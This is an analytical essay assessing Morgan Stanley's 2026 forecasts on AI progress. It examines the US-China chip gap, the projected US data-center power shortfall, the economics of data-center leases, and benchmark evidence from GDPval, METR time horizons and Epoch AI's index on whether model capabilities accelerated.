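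China is short of AI chips. The January notes compare the American laboratories' 25,000 exaFLOPs with the less than 1,000 sold each year by Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it measures a stock built up over years against one company's annual sales and omits the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers already have. But satellite images support the general picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. An Alibaba site at Zhangbei is bigger, at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, but still has only a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity.

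Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, concluded that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

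The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed, however, though Byrd had expected the Chinese models to fall behind. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The new American models were supposed to pull away by the end of June. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result.

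Percentages of this kind can understate how far behind a model is. If the best American model gets 95% of a test right and the best Chinese model 89%, the Chinese score is about 6% lower, but the Chinese model fails more than twice as often. Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a May 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose makers release the parameters for anyone to run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also put the lag at four months, which is at the short end of the historical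 range, and found the Chinese models much cheaper to use.

The best evidence for Byrd's view comes from computer security. In tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This gap is much larger than the general indexes imply. Chinese developers may have caught up mainly on the skills that popular tests measure, or American ones may have trained harder on security, but we can't tell which from one test in one field.

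A hundredfold disadvantage in chip production led to a lag of only a few months, partly because production is a poor measure of what a laboratory needs for a single training run. A developer with a few tens of thousands of good chips can still train a large model, though more slowly. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China examined that claim in August in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese developers have also designed models that use only part of their parameters for each token. According to the January notes, halving the number of active parameters halves the cost of a query. These developers also release their models' weights, which lets customers supply the chips for inference. Inference takes up about half of OpenAI's compute.

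On the evidence up to December 2026, the forecast that Chinese laboratories would fall behind was wrong for general ability but may have been right for some demanding skills. The forecast had no end date, so it could still come true as China's chip deficit grows. Export policy could also change the result. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In March, Byrd had anticipated pressure for such exports, suggesting that China might use its control of rare earth minerals to obtain the best American technology.

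By July, Morgan Stanley's analysts had become less confident. They wrote that "Chinese open-weight models may become a greater competitive threat to American frontier LLMs" and that this could lower spending on compute for training. The Indian news agency ANI quoted their report in *AI Compute Demand to Outstrip Supply* (2026).

### The 74-gigawatt calculation

The bank also counted electricity. Its power model takes the bank's semiconductor analysts' forecast of chip sales and converts it into electricity demand from data centers worldwide. It then assigns a share to the United States, a little over half according to the January notes. Byrd went through the American figures on stage on March 5, in Morgan Stanley's conference episode.

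The United States needs about 74 gigawatts of data centers through 2028, for AI and other purposes. About ten gigawatts were recently built or under construction, and another 15 had new access to the grid. That leaves

$$74 - 10 - 15 = 49$$

gigawatts without a conventional source of power. This is the gross shortfall, and the same number is in Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), an article from February 27.

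The bank then subtracted the power developers could obtain by other means. The largest source was converted Bitcoin sites, which Byrd estimated could supply 10 to 15 gigawatts. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of computers that already have large power connections, so a developer can replace the machines and avoid waiting for a new grid connection. Gas turbines at the data centers would provide much of the rest. Renewable energy, sites beside nuclear plants, and fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, would also contribute, though Byrd had become "less bullish" about nuclear.

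According to Lichtenberg, the March client note projected a net shortfall of nine to 18 gigawatts, or 12% to 25%, after these workarounds. The percentages are shares of the 74 gigawatts. The bank was therefore expecting the workarounds to deliver 31 to 40 gigawatts in under three years, at least three times what developers had recently built or had under construction. If Bitcoin sites supplied ten to 15 gigawatts of that, the other methods would have to supply 16 to 30.

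The net shortfall is a small difference between large numbers, so the forecast could be badly wrong even if every input were nearly right. A net shortfall of nine gigawatts would shrink to less than two if demand turned out 10% lower than 74 gigawatts, and grow to more than 16 if demand were 10% higher. The shortfall is also measured against planned data centers, so a shortfall of 18 gigawatts would mean that developers delay projects, move them abroad or never start them, not that homes lose power.

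### How the forecast changed

The bank revised the shortfall several times, and many press accounts quote one figure without specifying whether it is gross or net.

| Date | Gross shortfall | Net shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 44 gigawatts | About 13 gigawatts, up to 20% |
| February 10, 2026 | 47 gigawatts | 10% to 20% |
| February 27 to March 5 | 49 gigawatts | 10% to 20% |
| Client note, March | None reported | 9 to 18 gigawatts, 12% to 25% |
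| April | 55 gigawatts | 18% to 30% |
| August | 38 gigawatts | None reported |

The first row comes from Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025), and the second from Morgan Stanley's February 10 episode. The gross figure rose by a quarter from November to April. The net range also rose, so by the bank's own estimates the workarounds were not keeping up with demand.

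The August figure is harder to interpret, and the drop from 55 to 38 gigawatts is not good evidence that the shortage had shrunk by nearly a third. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, reported the August figure as a shortfall "between 2026 and 2028" before workarounds, whereas the bank had described its earlier estimates as running "through 2028". Some of the January report's capital spending projections covered 2025 to 2028. If the power model had also started in 2025, moving its start to 2026 would remove a year of demand from the total. Developers had also completed projects since April, and the bank may have lowered its demand forecast. Each of these would reduce the gross shortfall, but only lower demand or faster construction would mean the shortage was easing.

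### Whether the shortage is overstated

Independent projections also show tight power supply, but over a longer period than Morgan Stanley's forecast. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026), a report from an energy conference in April, cited projections that some of the largest US grid operators would face a shortfall of dozens of gigawatts within ten years. Morgan Stanley expected a shortage on that scale within three years, before accounting for workarounds.

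Forecasts for individual companies make the bank's total look possible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year. Together they had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so they alone would add roughly seven to nine gigawatts in 2026. Some of that will be outside the United States, but many other companies are building too.

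Sceptics can point out that the queues for grid connections greatly exaggerate demand, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data-center projects. Requests to connect to the state's grid had passed 474 gigawatts, about nine-tenths of it for data centers. Those data-center requests alone were nearly six times what Morgan Stanley thought the whole country needed. The objection seriously weakens forecasts that add up connection requests, but it matters much less for the bank's forecast, which starts with chips.

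A different weakness of the bank's method is that it assumes customers will buy the forecast number of chips and install a fixed share of them in the United States. If American sites cannot get power, buyers may order fewer chips or put them elsewhere, which would shrink the predicted shortfall without any increase in the power supply. Better equipment also allows a developer short of electricity to serve more users each year. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, while its computing power more than quadrupled. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for raw computing power, partly because newer chips have better memory and connections.

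The price of electricity is unlikely to stop developers. According to the January notes, halving the price of power makes an LLM query only 4% cheaper. That implies that electricity is about 8% of the cost of a query, so paying twice the usual price would raise a developer's costs by about 8%. This supports the bank's assumption that companies will pay for expensive turbines and fuel cells. The difficulty is getting power soon enough. Some regions already have waits of five to seven years for a grid connection, by the bank's August estimate, and makers of turbines and transformers cannot expand quickly.

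Developers' behaviour suggests that the scarcity is real. The January notes describe a lease for Anthropic, guaranteed by Google, whose terms implied paying about four times the normal price of power. A company that expected plentiful electricity within a year or two would have little reason to accept those terms.

### The "15-15-15" lease

According to Lichtenberg, the bank's March note described an emerging "15-15-15" pattern in data-center deals, with a 15-year lease, a 15% yield, and $15 of net value to the owner per watt of capacity. The yield is the annual rent minus running costs, divided by the cost of the building. The bank has not published the calculation behind the $15, so the construction cost in the following illustration is an assumption.

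**Illustration.** A developer converts a 100-megawatt site for $12 per watt, or $1.2 billion, without the chips, which the tenant buys. At a 15% yield the rent is $180 million a year. Over 15 years the tenant pays

$$15 \times \$180\ \text{million} = \$2.7\ \text{billion},$$

which is $1.5 billion more than the building cost, or $15 per watt.

The calculation gives exactly $15 because it assumes a cost of $12. It also treats a dollar in 2041 as equal to a dollar today. If the developer discounts future rent at 8% a year, the 15 payments are worth about $1.54 billion, and the gain falls to $3.40 per watt plus whatever the building is worth at the end. The gain returns to $15 only if an investor values the property as if the rent would continue indefinitely, accepting a return of about 6.7% a year. That is a reasonable way to price a building in a good location, but it depends on finding another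 tenant after the first one leaves.

Even the lower figure could be attractive to companies that own Bitcoin sites. Byrd told the March conference that investors used to value these companies at $1 to $2 per watt, while deals to build data centers and lease them to large cloud companies had created $10 to $18 of value per watt.

Lease length matters most in the calculation. At a 15% yield, the developer needs six years and eight months of rent to recover the cost, before interest. In the illustration, a ten-year lease without renewal earns $6 per watt above cost instead of $15, and a five-year lease loses $3 per watt.

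A report by the credit-rating agency Moody's therefore poses a problem for the bank's formula. According to GlobeSt, a property news site, Moody's found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle were negotiating leases shorter than the traditional ten to 15 years, often with options to renew, to match the life of the equipment inside. In return, tenants often guarantee part of the building's value at the end of the lease, which covers some of the landlord's loss if they leave. The five companies had lease commitments of $969 billion, more than two-thirds of it for leases that had not yet begun. By August the total had passed $1.2 trillion, though that figure covered six companies, including the cloud company CoreWeave.

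Moody's and Morgan Stanley may both be right about different deals. An owner with power available immediately can demand a 15-year lease from a tenant in a hurry, while Amazon or Microsoft can insist on better terms elsewhere. But if short leases become normal, landlords will carry more of the risk that demand for AI fades, and $15 per watt will be optimistic. Morgan Stanley helps finance data centers, so it has a stake in the outcome.

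### Opposition, labor and delay

Morgan Stanley's January predictions included a backlash against data centers over electricity prices, and the notes cite a poll of 2,200 US voters in which 31% considered AI data centers "very responsible" for rising prices. Weaver said on February 10 that local opposition was already causing developers to cancel or delay projects, but gave no count. Weaver also said the voters' complaint was only partly justified, because data centers were driving up bills in some areas, such as the Mid-Atlantic, but not nationwide.

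By August, Weaver's team was writing that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and that developers must assess political resistance as they would land, power or labor. The analysts distinguished objections that a developer can address through design, such as water use, from wider "societal objections" that no design will satisfy. They also thought opposition grew faster than a project's size, which is a problem for AI laboratories because the largest training runs favor very large sites. New York had a threshold of 50 megawatts for stricter treatment, Maine had one of 20, and policymakers had proposed one of 100 in Delaware. The campuses that train leading models use hundreds of megawatts or more.

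State governments added costs and delays. The Texas audit requires developers to disclose their electricity needs, water use, ownership and public incentives. The bank expected the audit to disrupt schedules without reducing demand much. In Virginia, regulators ordered the utility Dominion Energy to make large new customers help pay for the substations and lines built for them. The bank did not expect a national moratorium, because the federal government regarded computing power as a strategic asset in its competition with China.

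The effect of local opposition is hard to express in gigawatts, because a developer refused in one county may move the project to the next. Opposition does make off-grid workarounds less certain, since on-site gas turbines avoid the queue for the grid but still expose neighbours to noise and emissions.

Labor is a separate constraint that money cannot quickly remove. Byrd said in March that the United States needed hundreds of thousands more electricians and that moving workers into the trade would take years. Off-grid power does little to help, because a site with its own turbines needs electricians too.

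### Whether electricity limited the models of 2026

The models that Byrd expected between April and June were trained on chips that companies had mostly installed by the winter, and those chips had power. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, New Carlisle reached 470,000 H100 equivalents in December 2025 and 690,000 in March, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio reached 760,000 in May. Colossus 2 then passed a million. The record shows no pause to suggest that a national electricity shortage had stopped the biggest projects. In the bank's February article, developers expected power constraints in 2027 and 2028.

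Computing power was nevertheless scarce in 2026, mainly because customers wanted more of it than anyone had planned for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published in April, reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure during the year, but that the industry was still not buying enough to meet demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and by May the company had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30%. The shortage can slow research indirectly, since chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the scarcity came from electricity and how much from the supply of chips.

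The main limit on AI computing may be shifting from chips towards electricity. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total and more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. Those chips would need about two gigawatts if they were as efficient as Google's existing ones. Money seems less likely to run out first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an August study of Anthropic's expansion, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

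Known construction plans point to slower growth after 2026. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double every ten months instead of every seven, though developers may still announce or speed up other sites. Another LessWrong analysis, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects that the text-prediction stage of training will grow only about 11 times between the models of 2028 and those of 2031. A tenfold increase would then take nearly three years, about twice as long as it has taken since 2020.

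A national shortfall of 12% to 25% would affect developers unevenly, and smaller developers and ordinary cloud customers would run short first. The five leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can keep growing for a few years by outbidding everyone else for sites and chips. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, extra compute could improve their models only as fast as the world builds data centers and power plants.

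## Benchmark results before and after the forecast window

Chip counts can show that a laboratory was able to train a much larger model, but measuring how much better the model is requires testing it. Morgan Stanley's analysts relied mainly on GDPval, which covers office work, and METR's time horizons, which mostly cover software. Scores on both were rising quickly before the bank made its forecast, so a high score in June 2026 is weak evidence of a jump unless it exceeds the earlier trend.

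### What GDPval measures

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's 1,320 tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a product to deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

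The published scores in that study come from 220 of the tasks. Experts in each task's occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and professionals. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They disagreed with each other in 29% of cases.

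A model's headline score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. If a share $t$ of comparisons end in ties and the rest split evenly, its score is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2},$$

or 55% when one comparison in ten is a tie.

The 83.0% that Lichtenberg reported for GPT-5.4 is far above that level. Experts usually judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's, which is impressive for tasks that take most of a working day. But it doesn't mean the model can do 83% of a professional's job. GDPval supplies all the context at the start, while in most jobs people spend part of their time working out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and they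 found that models did worse when the request contained less context. The score also doesn't measure how bad the other 17% of results were, which matters because an accountant who made a serious mistake on one job in six would lose most clients, even if the other work was excellent.

OpenAI designed the test and makes the model, so it had an interest in the result. Small changes in the set-up can also affect the score. When Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work rigorously, its score rose by five percentage points.

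### The climb from 24% to 71%

The bank used GDPval scores as evidence that progress was speeding up. Deep News' *The Long-Awaited AI Disruption Has Finally Arrived This Week*, which summarizes a February report by the bank, presents the rise from 24% for Grok 4 in July 2025 to 71% for GPT-5.2 in December as part of "a classic example of non-linear acceleration".

It takes at least three scores to show that improvement is accelerating, since two can show only its average rate. Grok 4 was also not the best model of its time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, available by August 2025, scored 47.6%. The bank knew this, because the notes on Byrd and Weaver's January report give the Anthropic score as 48%. Grok 4 often lost because it failed to provide a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. A developer can fix some of those faults without building a much more capable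 model.

The table adds the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit.

| Model | Date | GDPval score | Odds of a win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 4.9 |

The odds doubled about every seven weeks between the bank's two models. They doubled about every three months from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2, and at about the same rate from December to March. The best models were improving quickly, but at a steady rate. Patwardhan and colleagues had also found roughly linear improvement among OpenAI's models.

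### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays specialists in software, machine learning or computer security to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these specialists have about five years' experience on average but no previous knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

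METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which $p = 1/2$. The 50% is an average over very uneven results. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

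Time-horizon estimates become much less certain as models improve, because few of the tasks are long. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks to 228. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the update, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

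Morgan Stanley's analysts misread METR's measure, which affected their forecast of demand for computing power. According to Deep News, they thought METR had found that the average duration of AI work "per customer query" was doubling every seven months, and inferred that demand would grow even if the number of customers did not. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works, and METR does not study customer queries.

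### Where Byrd's eight hours came from

Byrd said that a model had reached about 15 hours, against an expected eight. This was almost certainly Claude Opus 4.6, whose result METR had published a week before Morgan Stanley's February 27 podcast.

The seven-month doubling time that Byrd cited does not lead to eight hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, and 11 months later it should have been

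$$1 \times 2^{11/7} \approx 3.0 \text{ hours}.$$

A more recent starting point gets closer. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months from there gives 6.8 hours. To get eight, the doubling time has to be about four months, whichever starting point one uses. METR's January update had in fact reported doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, and the first of these gives

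$$5.3 \times 2^{76/131} \approx 8 \text{ hours}.$$

Byrd probably took the expected value from the faster trend and the doubling time from the slower one. Fifteen hours is five times what the seven-month trend predicted from March 2025, but less than twice what the faster trend predicted, so the result is less surprising when compared with the faster trend.

On March 3, METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 after correcting a statistical mistake in its measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the new figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. At the faster rate, 12 hours is about two and a half months ahead of schedule, and the expected eight hours is well inside the range. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that the length of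 task Opus 4.6 could complete with 80% success was on the trend or slightly below it. Opus 4.6 was clearly a strong model, but its score was poor evidence of the break from trend that Byrd described.

### The models of April to June 2026

Anthropic made the most conspicuous announcement of the forecast period on April 7, a week into the period, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026), a technical report by Anthropic, describes "a striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. Morgan Stanley's analysts were very likely referring to this model when they wrote in April that an unreleased model was a step change.

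The table lists the main models for which results are available.

| Laboratory | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, not public | 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | Close to the company's earlier trend |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Fable 5: 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, 161 on Epoch AI's index |
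| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Spring | 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro; Pro version 159 on Epoch AI's index |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 | Spring | No METR time horizon at first |

SWE-bench Pro is a set of real software engineering tasks, and Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. Google and Meta are harder to assess because the Google model in Anthropic's April comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predates the window, and METR's log of measurements up to May 2026 includes no Meta models.

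Fable 5 brought this level of ability to ordinary customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it was the first model of its class on general release. Anthropic explained that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that, unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as those about cyberattacks or bioweapons, to the weaker Opus 4.8. This affects fewer than 5% of sessions. The public had only a few days with the model before a US government order took it offline until July 1.

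How strong Mythos Preview's results look depends heavily on the comparison. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the April system card, includes scores for three earlier models. In the next table, "best earlier model" means the highest scorer among Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Best earlier model | Mythos Preview | Fall in failures against best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
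| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.8% | 80.8% | 93.9% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 75.1% | 82% | 28% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 40.0% | 44.4% | 56.8% | 22% |
| USAMO 2026 (US mathematical olympiad) | 42.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 4% |

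Mythos Preview was much better at programming than any earlier model. On SWE-bench Pro it failed about half as often as GPT-5.4, which would satisfy the ten-for-two rule if "twice as capable" means half as many failures. Anthropic's olympiad score rose from 42.3% to 97.6% in two months, but most of that rise was catching up with GPT-5.4, which had already reached 95.2%.

The improvement was also uneven between companies. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, less than one point above GPT-5.4. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with ten times the compute, as Byrd's forecast for the "big five" implied, the extra compute did not produce a jump on this test. The available results from the window indicate a large advance in software at Anthropic and smaller ones elsewhere.

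### Whether progress broke from its earlier trend

Users had much better models in June than in March. Whether progress had also sped up is a separate question, and the answer depends on which earlier trend one extends. From one hour in March 2025 to June 2026 is 15 months, so the seven-month trend predicts

$$2^{15/7} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours},$$

while doubling every 3.6 months gives

$$2^{15/3.6} \approx 18 \text{ hours}.$$

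Opus 4.5 had passed 4.4 hours in November 2025, months before the bank named its dates, so beating the first prediction would have meant little, and the second is the fairer test. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, had already estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

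METR could not precisely measure the new models. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Others converted scores from Anthropic's composite index into time horizons. Todd got about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same model, got 87. Either figure would have been well above the 3.6-month trend, which predicted about 12 hours for April. But both depend on an index that Anthropic calculated, and both exceed the longest task in METR's suite, which Todd gives as 30 hours.

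Either figure would also have exceeded Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low.

METR published a larger update in November, with longer, more open-ended tasks. In the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is consistent with the earlier trend but does not show whether Mythos Preview was above it in April.

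Epoch AI's index allows a more definite test and has the advantage of covering more than software. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the pace went from about 8.2 points a year to 15.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025. Continuing at the faster pace for the 203 days until Fable 5's release gives

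$$154.0 + 15.5 \times \frac{203}{365} \approx 162.6.$$

Fable 5 scored 161, slightly below the prediction, though the difference is smaller than the margin of error on Gemini 3 Pro's score (151.5 to 158.4). If progress had doubled in speed again after November, the score would have been about 171.

The strongest evidence of a break comes from Anthropic's version of the index, which uses some internal tests. The company fitted one line to the scores of its models up to a chosen date and another to those of later models, then compared the slopes. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page of notes on the April system card, reports that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the second line starts at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it starts at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on one new model, Mythos Preview, whose score is uncertain because most of the tests in the index were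 too easy for it.

Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, did not continue the jump. According to figures that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. The Opus 4.7 score suggests that the gain was limited to one unusually strong model and had not yet spread to the company's other work. It doesn't show that the jump had reversed, because Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview.

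Byrd would presumably credit the extra compute. Todd thinks the two most likely explanations are an unusually large training run and chance, including the possibility that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. An outside estimate of Mythos's training compute, about $10^{27}$ operations, would put it on the industry's usual trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and did not publish the details. Better methods and a larger model could both have contributed.

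Anthropic's capabilities may have accelerated over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR investigation, which concluded that they had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the finding is correct, the change came in autumn 2025, before the models Byrd was waiting for. The finding could also be true without the best available AI improving any faster, because a company that is catching up with its rivals improves faster than the frontier does.

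A clearer change in the pace of progress had come even earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checked which best predicted the later models' results. On three of four measures, progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit was one straight line for older models and a line two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and first appeared in 2024. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Several gradually steepening curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't rule out that progress is still speeding up.

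Another experiment supports the view that written reasoning made the difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon, measured without written reasoning, has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

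On the public measures, the best models of April to June 2026 continued a fast trend that had begun about two years earlier. Morgan Stanley's forecast was right if "non-linear" meant continued exponential growth. If it meant a jump above the existing trend, the evidence is one Anthropic model's result on Anthropic's own index.

### Results in research and computer security

Memorized solutions probably contributed little to Mythos Preview's olympiad score, because the problems were written for 2026. However, a contest for school students is still some way from research. Anthropic's tests include three AI development tasks that are closer to research and would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. Mythos Preview completed two of them, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

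Working from high-level human instructions, Mythos 5 trained a scientific model that, according to Anthropic, outperformed one recently published in the journal Science despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day as the models, but planned to publish this result in the following months.

In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos and saw it as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on a benchmark, although increased interest in looking for flaws could explain part of the rise. The newsletter also described a new test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to improve by playing.

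### Saturation, contamination and reliability

A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Mythos Preview beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.2 points, which is almost no evidence of how the two compare. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warned of the same problem with time horizons, since even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. Saturation hides both acceleration and slowdown, so the lack of a visible break in 2026 is weaker evidence of a steady pace than it would have been a year earlier.

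For a harder test with 50 new 32-hour tasks, timing two people on each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that AI has no scale on which each unit represents the same amount of ability, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot call one improvement a leap and another a small step. The shape of a trend depends partly on the units. Time horizons curve sharply upward when plotted in hours but form a fairly straight line when plotted in doublings. The objection applies to the trend tests above as much as to the bank's claim. Those tests can show that scores on a given scale continued their earlier trend, but not whether ability did.

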